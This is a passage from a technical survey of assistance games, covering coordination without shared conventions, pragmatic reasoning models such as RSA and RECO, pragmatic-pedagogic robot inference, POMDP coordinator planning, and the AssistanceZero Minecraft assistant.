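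Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play program and one with a strong self-play program. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. The Other-Play program did better on 15 of 20 matched decks, tied on two and did worse on three. The researchers call these results preliminary. The gain is large for such a small study, but the study tested only one card game, and the researchers had to specify its symmetries in advance.

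Other-Play assumes that the partner uses the same method, recognizes the same symmetries and shares no labels with the robot. Hu and colleagues argued that under these assumptions it was the best method both players could adopt. Treutlein and colleagues showed that it can fail when several strategies tie for the best Other-Play score. In their example, two players choose between two levers twice, earning 1 point each time they match and losing 1 each time they don't. They have to choose at random the first time. If they match, they can coordinate the second time by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either rule earns 0.5 points on average if both players follow it, but they lose 0.5 on average if one repeats and the other switches.

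Treutlein and colleagues fix this by giving both players the same function for ranking tied strategies, and they prove that the result is optimal for partners without shared labels. Their function is a neural network with random weights, generated from a seed that both players share. They consider this unsatisfactory because the problem was supposed to rule out arbitrary agreements made in advance. They suggest letting designers agree only on general ideas, not on seeds, parameters or code. For example, a shared preference for simple strategies could lead both players to repeat a choice that worked. A person might well have that preference too, but she couldn't guess how a random neural network would rank the strategies.

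## Stopping after a few rounds of reasoning

Two strangers can arrive at matching strategies without prior agreement if they reason from the same starting point. Behavioral economists study players who reason for only a few steps. In *level-k reasoning*, a level-0 player acts without thinking about the other player. A level-1 player plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 player plays the best response to level 1, and so on. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson used such a model in 1995 to explain how people play games that are new to them.

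Each level is one more step of iterated best response. If the strategies have stopped changing by level 3, further reasoning makes no difference. If they haven't, a level-3 player is responding to a strategy that the other player may not be using. In 2004, Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant called the *cognitive hierarchy* model, in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the level just below.

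### What "some" implies

Linguists use the same kind of reasoning to explain how listeners infer more than a speaker literally says. If a woman says that some of her friends are metalheads, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are. This conclusion, called a *scalar implicature*, goes beyond the literal meaning of her sentence, which would also be true if all her friends were metalheads.

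Franke (2011), in *Quantity implicatures, exhaustive interpretation, and rational conversation*, derives the implicature by iterated best response. Either only some of the friends are metalheads or all of them are, with equal probability. The speaker knows which is true and says "some" or "all". The listener guesses, and both earn 1 point if the guess is right. This is a one-round assistance game in which θ is the true case and the human's action is a message.

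A level-0 speaker says anything that is true. If only some of her friends are metalheads, she has to say "some". If all of them are, she says "some" half the time and "all" half the time. When the two cases are equally likely beforehand, a listener who hears "some" gives "only some" a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, so he guesses "only some". The speaker's best response is to say "all" whenever it is true. The listener's guesses then stay the same, so the process has reached a fixed point, and his guesses are always right.

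A listener in the cognitive hierarchy model might think that half of all speakers are literal and half say "all" whenever it is true. Someone whose friends are all metalheads would then say "some" only a quarter of the time, so a listener who hears "some" would assign "only some" a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125) = 0.8.

The reversed code, in which "all" means only some and "some" means every one, is also an equilibrium and gives the same payoff. Forbidding false messages would remove it, but Franke shows that this remedy fails in other cases. One is "You may take an apple or a pear." A guest usually concludes that she may choose either fruit, but the sentence is also literally true if only apples are allowed.

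Suppose three cases are equally likely: the host allows only apples, only pears, or either. The host can say "an apple", "a pear" or "an apple or a pear". Starting from a literal speaker, the steps are:

| Step | New strategy | J |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The host says anything true. | |
| 2 | The guest takes the name of one fruit to mean that only that fruit is allowed. After "an apple or a pear", she guesses one of the two single fruits. | 0.50 |
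| 3 | A host who allows one fruit names it. A host who allows either can't get a correct guess, so he still says anything true. | 0.67 |
| 4 | Only a host who allows either now says "an apple or a pear", so the guest takes it to mean that. | 0.78 |
| 5 | A host who allows either always says "an apple or a pear". | 1.00 |

The implicature of "some" takes one step of reasoning from the literal speaker, but this one takes three, so a guest who stopped after step 2 would get it wrong.

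The run also depends on how the host breaks a tie in step 3. Franke assumes that speakers who are otherwise indifferent stick to the literal meaning, so the host still says "an apple or a pear" some of the time. If he always said "an apple" instead, nobody would use the longer message and the loop could stop at 0.67.

In another equilibrium, every message is true and every guess is right, but "an apple or a pear" means only apples and "an apple" means either fruit. The Intuitive Criterion can't rule this equilibrium out because every message is used. Franke's method avoids it by starting from the literal meanings.

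### Noisy speakers

A player who always picks the best option makes all-or-nothing choices. Degen and Franke found patterns in how people use referring expressions that such a model doesn't predict. The *rational speech act* (RSA) model, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, gives the speaker a softmax response instead. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, write one round of it as

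S(u | m) ∝ exp(α · [log L(m | u) − C(u)])

L(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) · P(m)

Here m is the meaning, u is the utterance, C(u) is the effort of saying it, and P(m) is the prior. S gives the speaker's choice probabilities, and L gives the listener's beliefs. α plays the same role as β. The speaker's value for an utterance is the log of the probability the listener assigns to the true meaning, minus C(u). If all utterances take the same effort, S is proportional to L raised to the power α.

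In the metalhead example, a literal listener who hears "some" gives each case a probability of 1/2, and one who hears "all" is certain that all the friends are metalheads. With α = 1, a speaker whose friends are all metalheads gives "some" a weight of 1/2 and "all" a weight of 1, so she says "some" with probability 1/3. The next listener, on hearing "some", then believes "only some" with probability 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75.

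| α | Literal listener | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 | 1 |

The number of rounds matters most at intermediate values of α. A single round gives nearly the final answer when α = 4, whereas when α = 1 the belief keeps rising but doesn't reach certainty in any finite number of rounds.

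### What the noisy loop climbs

The earlier proof that the loop stops doesn't cover softmax responses, because a noisy update can lower J. Zaslavsky and colleagues found a different quantity that never falls in the RSA model:

G = H + α · U

U is the expected value of the speaker's utterances. H is the entropy of her choices given the meaning, which measures how random they are. Their proof treats the two updates separately:

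1. Hold the listener fixed. Of all possible speakers, the one who maximizes G is exactly the softmax speaker.
2. Hold the speaker fixed. H doesn't depend on the listener, so the listener who maximizes U also maximizes G. Since the value is a logarithm, that listener is the one who follows Bayes' rule.

G has an upper limit, so its value must converge. G has zero slope at the loop's fixed points. It isn't concave in both strategies together, so the loop may settle at a point that is only a local maximum.

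The argument carries over to an assistance game with a softmax human and a robot that responds exactly. Let G be the entropy of the human's actions given θ, plus β times J. The human's softmax response maximizes G against a fixed robot. The robot's best response maximizes J and leaves the entropy unchanged. A designer who runs this loop should therefore log G as well as J, because a fall in G means that the program has a bug, while a fall in J may be harmless. The proof does not work as it stands if the robot is noisy too. The robot's randomness matters more after actions that the human takes often, so her update changes the robot's contribution to the total entropy.

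Suppose the players in the tea and coffee example begin with a perfect code, worth 1 point, and the person then updates to a softmax response with β = 1. She sends the right signal with probability e/(e + 1), or about 0.73, so J falls from 1 to 0.73. The entropy of her choices rises from 0 to 0.58, so G rises from 1 to 1.31.

Zaslavsky and colleagues show that deeper RSA reasoning can reduce expected utility, disproving a conjecture that it always increases it. In one simulation with three meanings and three utterances, utility rises with depth when α is 1.2 and falls when α is 0.9. They prove that α = 1 is the critical value when the meanings are equally likely, there are as many utterances as meanings, all utterances take the same effort, and every utterance could apply at least slightly to every meaning. G is highest when each meaning has its own utterance if α is above 1, but if α is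 below 1, it is highest when the speaker chooses at random and the listener learns nothing.

In the drinks example, suppose the robot at first thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that left means tea and right means coffee. Each round of RSA raises those odds to the power α.

- With α = 2, the odds become 81 to 1 and then 6,561 to 1.
- With α = 1, they stay at 9 to 1.
- With α = 0.5, they fall to 3 to 1, then to 1.7 to 1, and eventually approach even odds, at which the signal means nothing.

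In the metalhead example, information can't be lost completely because "all" is false when only some of the friends are metalheads. The belief therefore settles at 0.75 when α is 0.5. The threshold at 1 is specific to logarithmic values, so a designer shouldn't expect the same threshold for β in an assistance game scored in ordinary points.

If noise is too high, extra rounds of reasoning make communication worse, which is one reason to stop early. Another is that the limit of the iteration may not be the best prediction of a real person. When Zaslavsky and colleagues compared RSA with choices from an online experiment, its predictions improved over the first few rounds and then got worse.

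### Choosing a goal instead of a stopping point

A model that stops after a set number of rounds depends on both the starting strategy and the number. Jacob, Farina and Andreas (2023), in *Regularized Conventions*, object that such models can be very sensitive to these details. In their alternative, called RECO, each player maximizes

expected payoff − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

where π is the player's strategy and τ is a default, such as the ordinary meanings of words. D is the KL divergence between them, and λ sets how heavily the player is penalized for departing from the default. When λ is large the players stay near the default, and when it is small they are free to adopt whatever code works best. Against a fixed partner, the best strategy of this kind multiplies the default probability of each choice by exp(value/λ), with λ rescaled to allow for the number of meanings.

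If the default in the metalhead example is the literal speaker and the literal listener, the equilibrium belief in "only some" after "some" is 0.66 with a rescaled λ of 1 and 0.96 with λ = 0.3. There is only one equilibrium at each λ, so the starting point doesn't affect the answer. The reversed code can't be an equilibrium, because the default gives zero probability to saying "all" when it is false, and giving that choice any positive probability carries an infinite penalty.

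The method also handles a case that standard RSA cannot. "I got the car to start" suggests that starting it was difficult, while "I started the car" doesn't. Both sentences are literally true whether or not it was difficult, so a literal listener learns nothing from which one the speaker chose. An RSA speaker therefore chooses by length alone, and later listeners learn nothing from the choice either. In RECO, effort counts in proportion to how often a meaning comes up, but the penalty for leaving the default weights all meanings equally. Speakers therefore use the short sentence more consistently for the common meaning, and the two sentences begin to differ in meaning.

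Jacob and colleagues compute the strategies with an algorithm whose average play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium* of the penalized game. The players' choices in such an equilibrium may be correlated, and neither player would gain by committing in advance to a single strategy. This condition is weaker than a fixed point. RECO fits human judgments about as well as RSA or slightly better. Across four reference tasks, the best correlations were 96 percent for RECO, 95 percent for RSA and 90 percent for a single best response.

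For an assistance game, the literal human's strategy is a natural default. A designer could then represent a person who teaches a little but stays close to what she would do alone. The designer has to choose λ instead of a number of rounds.

### From the literal human to the pragmatic robot

The block task has the same structure as the metalhead example. A side block is like "some", because it fits both shapes, and a top block is like "all", because it fits only one. If the robot expects a person who wants the tall shape to start on top, it can take a side block to mean the wide shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reach this conclusion through a chain of four hypothetical players:

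| Label | Player | How the player chooses |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Literal human | Does what would be best if she worked alone |
| R1 | Literal robot | Infers θ on the assumption that she is H0, then gives a softmax response |
| H2 | Pedagogic human | Chooses the action that earns most once R1 has replied |
| R3 | Pragmatic robot | Infers θ on the assumption that she is H2, then gives an exact best response |

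Only the pragmatic robot acts in the real world. It simulates the other three to interpret the human's action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give both human models softmax responses, then take the limit as β goes to infinity, where the humans choose only their best actions.

The payoffs for the block task are the ones given earlier. As matrices, with rows for her block and columns for the robot's, each in the order side, top, they are

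wide: [[2, 0], [0, −2]]  tall: [[0, 2], [2, 0]]

Let b be the prior probability that she wants the wide shape. A literal human who wants the tall shape starts at the side half the time, so after a side block the literal robot's belief in the wide shape is

p = b/(b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b/(1 + b)

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this an *inference ceiling*. More generally, suppose k actions are equally good for the true goal, and m actions, including all k of those, are equally good for a rival goal. After seeing one of the k shared actions, the literal robot's belief in the true goal can't exceed mb/(mb + k(1 − b)). In the block task, k is 1 and m is 2, so when b is 1/4 the ceiling is the limit of 0.4 found earlier. If the two sets are identical, the literal robot learns nothing from the action.

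### Where exact best responses stall

After a side block, the literal robot expects 2p from another side block and 2(1 − p) from a top block. It plays side only if p is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3. After a top block, it is sure that she wants the tall shape, so it plays side.

If b is below 1/3, the robot therefore always plays the opposite of what it sees, and the result is the tall shape whatever she does. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot *incorrigible* in the short term, because she cannot correct it. Its average score is 2(1 − b), since the pair earns 2 when she wants the tall shape and nothing when she wants the wide one.

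Her exact best response doesn't help because all her strategies tie. A program that keeps her current strategy when there is a tie stops there, with the same score as the block task's poorer equilibrium.

| b | Ceiling on belief in wide | Literal robot's reply to side | J when exact loop stops | J with pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | top | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | top | 1.5 | 2 |
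| 0.30 | 0.46 | top | 1.4 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | side | 2 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | side | 2 | 2 |

The exact loop works when b is above 1/3, because she then has a strict reason to start the tall shape on top, as she did earlier when the two shapes were equally likely.

### How a little noise breaks the tie

Now let the literal robot respond with softmax noise. Let x be the probability that it plays side after side, and y the probability that it plays top after top. Her expected payoffs are:

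| | She starts at the side | She starts on top |
|---|---|---|
| She wants wide | 2x | −2y |
| She wants tall | 2(1 − x) | 2(1 − y) |

If she wants the wide shape, side is better because x and y are both positive. If she wants the tall shape, top is better whenever x is greater than y. The softmax formula gives

x = 1/(1 + exp(β(2 − 4p)))  y = 1/(1 + exp(2β))

Since p is positive, 2 − 4p is less than 2, so x is greater than y for every β above 0. Any nonzero b, however small, breaks the tie in favor of the right code.

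With b = 1/4 and β = 1, x is 0.40 and y is 0.12. A person who wants the wide shape expects a payoff of 0.80 from starting at the side and −0.24 from starting on top. A person who wants the tall shape expects 1.20 from the side and 1.76 from the top. The robot departs from its preferred reply fairly often after a side block, because it is unsure of the goal, but rarely after a top block, because it is certain. Someone who wants the tall shape starts on top to avoid the higher risk of a mistake, while someone who wants the wide shape starts at the side because the robot's mistake is the only chance of getting it.

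The pragmatic robot expects this behavior, so it takes side to mean wide and top to mean tall. It completes the right shape in both cases, so J is 2. The earlier remedy for ties, checking every tied strategy before stopping, finds the same pair, but noise selects the useful strategy without a search.

The amount of noise matters if the human is noisy too. In the next table, b is still 1/4 and the pedagogic human has a softmax response with β = 10. The first column is the noise parameter of the literal robot she has in mind.

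| Literal robot's β | Advantage of top if she wants tall | Pragmatic robot's belief in wide after side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

At β = 0.1 the literal robot plays almost at random, so the human has little reason to prefer either move when she wants the tall shape. At β = 10 the literal robot is so close to an exact best response that the tie has nearly returned. The pragmatic robot's belief then falls below 1/2, and the pragmatic robot makes the same mistake as the literal one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that for b below 1/3, the human's β must grow exponentially with the robot's to keep her signals clear. A perfectly rational human would exploit any advantage, however small.

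### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this chain reaches an optimal pair in a class of games they call *action-separable*. A game belongs to the class, for a given state and prior, if it meets two conditions:

- **Each goal has its own action.** The pedagogic human's best actions for one θ are never among her best actions for another.
- **Signaling is free.** If she takes one of those actions and a robot that knows θ replies to it, the pair earns the full-information value.

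The proof has four steps:

1. The human takes one of her best actions for the true θ. A perfectly rational pedagogic human would never take that action under any other θ, so Bayes' rule raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the true θ to 1.
2. The robot now gives the same reply as a robot that had known θ from the start.
3. Because signaling is free, the pair earns the full-information value under every θ.
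4. No pair can earn more than that, so this pair is optimal and therefore also an equilibrium.

The theorem covers games with many time steps as well as single rounds. The players value the future as if the robot will know θ from the next step onward. This assumption holds here because the first action reveals θ, though it is usually too optimistic.

The paperclip game also fails the second condition, because making one of each reduces the person's own reward by up to 0.11 points.

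### The algorithm

*Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response* checks the two conditions and, if they hold, returns the code:

1. Compute the literal human's best actions for each θ.
2. For each human action, compute the literal robot's belief and its noisy replies.
3. Use those replies to compute the pedagogic human's value for every action under every θ.
4. For each θ, list her best actions. If an action is already on the list for another θ, stop and report that the game isn't separable.
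5. If an action on the list can't reach the full-information value, stop with the same report.
6. Otherwise return the lists.

When the robot sees an action, it looks up the matching θ and plays the best reply for that θ. The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. With ten preferences and ten actions for each player, the algorithm needs on the order of 1,000 evaluations, about the same as computing one exact best response for the robot. It also needs the full-information values, and computing these in a longer game requires solving a planning problem for each θ.

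This speed doesn't conflict with the 63 percent limit that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved, because that limit applies to methods that must handle every assistance game. The algorithm gives no answer for games outside its class, and any code it returns is optimal.

A designer could also look for a free code directly, by listing the actions for each goal that still allow the full-information value and then giving every goal a different action from its own list. This is a matching problem, which computers can solve efficiently. In the block task, the wide shape's list contains only side, so the tall shape has to use top. When several matchings exist, the chain gives a reason to pick one, since both players can start from what she would do alone.

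### What the result leaves open

The two conditions exclude many games where assistance would be useful. In the navigation experiments, for example, the person gave up some reward to make the demonstrations instructive. A person with ten possible wishes and three buttons can't give each wish its own button. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work any actions that only narrow down the possible goals. They also assume that the players share the prior and that the person acts as the pedagogic human would.

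Their experiment is a computer calculation for two goals and one arrangement of blocks, with no human participants. The robots' beliefs, plotted over a range of priors and noise levels, follow the formulas. The literal robot stays under its ceiling, while the pragmatic robot approaches certainty as the human's β grows.

The pragmatic robot has little use for that certainty in this task, because it plays side whichever block it sees. A robot that always played side without inferring anything would also earn 2 once the person responded to it. The pragmatic robot does better than the literal robot because it doesn't undo the person's choice. A stronger test would use a game in which the robot's best move depends on the goal it infers.

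## Games that last many steps

In an action-separable game, the person's first action reveals θ, and what follows is ordinary planning. But in most tasks she reveals what she wants a little at a time, so her best action depends on what the robot already believes about θ.

For example, suppose the human wants tea, coffee, juice or water, with equal probability. She moves left or right twice, and then the robot pours one drink. They earn 1 point if it is the one she wants. Two moves make four sequences, so a code can give each drink its own sequence. Her first move separates hot drinks from cold ones, and her second picks one of the two that remain.

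If her strategy depends only on θ and how the room looks, and her first move doesn't change the room, she makes the same move twice unless she chooses at random. Without randomizing, the robot sees only two of the four sequences and pours the right drink half the time. Choosing her moves at random can raise this to at most five times in eight. To use the perfect code, she has to keep track of what the robot learned from her first move.

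### Why planning backward runs into trouble

The usual method for long problems is *dynamic programming*. The planner starts at the last step, finds the best action in every situation that could arise there, and uses the resulting values to choose actions at the step before. This works if some summary of the past contains everything that matters for future reward. When a single decision-maker can't see the whole situation, her belief about it is such a summary.

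Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain why the method doesn't carry over directly to several decision-makers who know different things. Each one's expected future reward depends on the others' strategies, including those they used earlier. In the drinks game, suppose the robot has seen her move left and then right. Under the code above, that might mean coffee. If her first move had instead separated tea and juice from coffee and water, the same two moves could mean juice. The planner can't calculate the value of the last step without knowing the strategy for the first step, which it hasn't chosen yet. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this dependence on her whole strategy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

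If the planner instead treated every history as a separate situation, a robot strategy would need an action for each one. With two players and ten actions each, there are 100 possible joint actions per step and 10¹⁰ possible histories after five steps.

### A coordinator who sees only public information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid the circularity by turning the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a planning problem in which one decision-maker acts without seeing the full state. They use an idea from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012), in which an imaginary coordinator sees only what all the players can see and gives each player a rule for choosing actions based on their private information.

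Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the saving with two players who each see one shared bit and one private bit, then choose between two actions. Each player has 2⁴ = 16 strategies, so there are 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can treat the two values of the shared bit separately. For each value, a player has only four rules for using the private bit, so there are 16 pairs of rules. The coordinator can therefore find the best strategies by comparing only 16 + 16 = 32 pairs.

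In an assistance game, θ is the only private information. The coordinator's problem at each step is:

1. It knows the state of the world and holds a belief b over θ.
2. It chooses a rule δ, which assigns a human action to each θ, and an action aᴿ for the robot.
3. The human applies δ to her true θ, and the robot takes aᴿ.
4. The coordinator sees her action aᴴ. It sets the probability of every θ with δ(θ) ≠ aᴴ to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1.

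The coordinator has just chosen the rule that produced her action, so the belief update no longer depends on an unknown strategy and dynamic programming works. In the drinks game, the first rule might be "left for tea or coffee, right for juice or water". The next rule depends on which pair remains.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that any pair of strategies in the game corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same value. The POMDP's hidden state combines the state of the world with θ, so there are only |S| × |Θ| hidden states. In a general game of this kind, the hidden state would have to include each player's history of private observations. The proof also shows that the robot's belief is a *sufficient statistic*, meaning that some optimal pair of strategies depends on the past only through the current state and that belief, though the human's strategy also uses θ.

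### Iterating on beliefs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that this result can justify approximate methods, including iterated best response, that use only the robot's belief. A designer can store the robot's strategy as a map from state and belief to an action, and the human's as a map from state, belief and θ to an action. With the robot's strategy fixed, the human again solves a separate planning problem for each θ.

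However, the robot's strategy includes a rule for updating its belief, and that rule assumes a particular human strategy. Once the human changes strategy, the robot's old belief is no longer the correct posterior, but her new strategy still depends on it. To respond exactly, the robot would have to track both the old belief, to predict her actions, and a corrected belief, to infer θ. The next round would add a third belief. A program that keeps only the newest belief computes an approximate response, so the proof that J never falls doesn't apply. The designer should compute J before and after each update, as with other approximate responses.

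The coordinator's problem is also still large. The coordinator chooses among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| actions at every step, because δ assigns a human action to every possible θ. With ten actions for each player and ten possible preferences, that is 10¹¹ choices per step.

### Letting the human choose separately for each preference

Malik and colleagues removed the exponential term in 2018. Their method uses *conditional plans*. A plan σ = (aᴿ, v) consists of a robot action now and a function v that assigns a follow-up plan to each human action. Let α_σ(x, θ) be the expected reward from following σ when the world is in state x and the human wants θ. If the coordinator gives her the rule δ, the value of the plan under belief b is

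Σ b(θ) · [r(x; θ) + γ Σ T(x′ | x, δ(θ), aᴿ) · α_v(δ(θ))(x′, θ)]

The outer sum runs over θ and the inner one over next states x′. The rule affects the term for each θ only through the action it assigns to that θ. Because the human knows θ, the best rule can pick each action separately, as in a single round, and the planner can build that choice into the value of the plan:

α_σ(x, θ) = r(x; θ) + γ · max over aᴴ of Σ T(x′ | x, aᴴ, aᴿ) · α_v(aᴴ)(x′, θ)

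A Bellman update computes values at one step from values at the next. With the modified Bellman update, the planner compares |Aᴿ| actions per step instead of |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|.

The formula contains no belief because a plan specifies the robot's response to each human action directly, so the planner doesn't need to know what the robot would believe after that action. The planner uses the belief only at the end, to pick the plan with the highest Σ b(θ) · α_σ(x, θ) at the starting state and prior. Malik and colleagues prove that this plan is optimal. It forms an optimal pair with the human's best response to it, so the designer doesn't have to alternate between optimizing the two players.

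The number of plans still grows quickly with the length of the game. If each player has three actions, there are 3 plans for one step, 81 for two and about 1.6 million for three. Solvers limit the number by keeping only plans that are best under at least one belief.

Malik and colleagues tested the update in a game where two players prepare ingredients for a recipe that only the human knows. With two ingredients, each player can prepare either one or do nothing, which determines the number of coordinator actions. The table gives times in seconds for the two-ingredient game.

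| Possible recipes | Coordinator's actions | Standard update | Modified update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 81 | 395 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 |

With three recipes, the modified update was about 3,500 times faster. With more recipes, the standard method ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. With a third ingredient, the standard method did not finish in two hours, while the modified version took five seconds. The same change improved solvers that approximate the answer by sampling, and one of the problems solved had about 10¹⁰ states. The times were measured on 2018 hardware, but the exponential saving does not depend on the machine.

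### When doing nothing is a message

In one example from Malik and colleagues, a person wants either a sandwich (one meat, two bread) or a soup (one meat, one bread, two tomatoes), and the robot begins by preparing meat. A literal human might start with bread for either meal, which leaves the robot unsure which one she wants. In the optimal solution, she prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would be a poor choice if she worked alone, but here the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich, because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup. Across their tests with three ingredients, the optimal pairs always made the right recipe, while the pairs with a literal human and a robot that expected one failed up to half the time.

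If the players have two turns each, they have four actions and the sandwich needs only three, so they can wait once and still finish it. But starting with bread could also signal a sandwich if the robot read it that way. The human's computed policy never starts with bread, so the solver again has to choose the robot's reply to an unused action.

For a noisy human, the modified update replaces the maximum with an average weighted by her choice probabilities. The proof of optimality covers only a perfectly rational human. With a noisy one, a solver that discards plans can miss the plan with the highest average. Suppose she has a softmax response with β = 5 and two actions, worth 1 and 0 once the robot has replied. She rarely chooses the worse action, and the average is 0.993. If the robot instead replies so that the worse action is worth 0.5, she chooses it more often and the average falls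 to 0.962. A solver could discard the first reply because it looks worse under every belief, even though it gives the higher average. A designer might still prefer the second, which loses less when she makes a mistake.

### The pragmatic-pedagogic recursion

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) had already modeled a noisy human in the multi-step game, using beliefs instead of plans. The robot has a belief about θ, the human needs a belief about the robot's belief, the robot needs a belief about hers, and so on. The paper ends this regress by requiring the human's way of choosing actions and the robot's way of interpreting them to be consistent with each other.

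In their version of the game, she sees the robot's action before she commits to her own. Let Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) be the value of both actions to someone with preference θ when the robot's belief is b. Four conditions must hold together:

πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ))

b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · b(θ)

πᴿ(s, b) = argmax over aᴿ of Σ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) · Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

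Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ · E[Q(s′, b′, aᴴ′, πᴿ(s′, b′); θ)]

Under these conditions, the human makes a softmax choice, the robot interprets it by Bayes' rule, the robot picks the action that is best on average over θ and her choices, and Q includes the value of later steps. The conditions are circular because Q depends on the next belief b′, b′ depends on her strategy, and her strategy depends on Q. The planner still works backward from the last step, but at each step it has to find a fixed point of these conditions instead of taking a maximum.

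There may be several fixed points. In the tea and coffee game with β = 2, both codes and the babbling equilibrium satisfy the conditions. Either code earns 0.88, because she occasionally sends the wrong signal, and babbling earns 0.5. Fisac and colleagues cite evidence that people are good at finding such equilibria but leave open how a robot should choose the one its user has in mind.

The cooking example has two recipes. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toasted bread but no spinach, while salad needs chopped tomatoes, toasted bread and chopped spinach. Either player can chop or slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. The human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. When she waits on her second turn, a pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would probably have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot, which assumes that she acts as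 if it already knew the recipe, sees the same actions but fails to work out that she wants soup.

With four recipes and no initial preference among them, Fisac and colleagues computed how often the pair would make the right one:

| Human's β | Literal human and literal robot | Pedagogic human and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| 5 | 46% | 97% |
| perfectly rational | 71% | 100% |

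When β is 1, the human's choices are so noisy that interpretation helps little. When β is 2.5, the pedagogic pair does about as well as a perfectly rational literal pair. These values are calculated for simulated humans who behave as the robot's model assumes.

The planner in this work divides the space of beliefs into a grid, so its answers are approximate. Even the exact coordinator's problem is hard, because planning in POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac report that the recursion is still too slow to run while a robot is working with someone, so they looked for games that one action can settle.

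### AssistanceZero: a best response at scale

Early solvers handled about ten possible preferences. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible preferences. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. The hidden preference parameter θ is the finished house. Placing or removing a block correctly earns 1 point, and a mistake loses 1. Each player has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are unavailable at any moment.

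Laidlaw and colleagues fix a model of the human and look for the assistant's best response to it. The fixed human is part of the assistant's environment, so the problem is a POMDP with no coordinator or rules δ, but it is still far too large for exact methods.

They first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts behavior directly from rewards. The resulting assistant barely helped. Most blocks that an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learned to place almost none. Its rewards also depended on the human's moves, which made the effect of its own moves hard to detect.

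AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible futures. AlphaZero needs to know the rules and the score, but here both the next state and the reward depend on the unseen θ. The network therefore also predicts the human's next action and the finished house. A search goes as follows:

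1. From the current history, pick an assistant action that looks valuable or that the search has seldom tried.
2. Draw a human action from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the new state, and average the reward over the predicted houses.
4. Continue until the search reaches a new situation, and let the network estimate the reward from there on.
5. Use the result to update the estimated value of each assistant action on the path.

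After many searches, the assistant favors the actions that the search chose most often. Training then adjusts the network's outputs to better match those choices and the rewards, human actions and houses that actually occurred.

The predicted house serves as the robot's belief, but the network learns it from examples instead of applying Bayes' rule. The network gives a probability for each block type at each location, about 11,000 numbers in all. These probabilities are enough because the score is a sum over blocks, so the assistant needs only the probabilities for one location to judge whether to place a brick there. The network also has a memory of what has happened so far. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the memory, the assistant's contribution fell from 25 percent of the house to about zero.

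In tests on new houses with a simulated human, the best PPO assistant built 7 percent of the house and AssistanceZero built 27 percent. With AssistanceZero, the simulated human needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80 percent of the house instead of 71 percent. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned to act well without it.

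### Where the human model came from

The quality of a best response depends on the human it responds to. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people over 18 building sessions. In half of them the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. They compared eight models, and the table shows three. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on people building alone. It is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what they did.

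| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 10 minutes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of all the sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation plus search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

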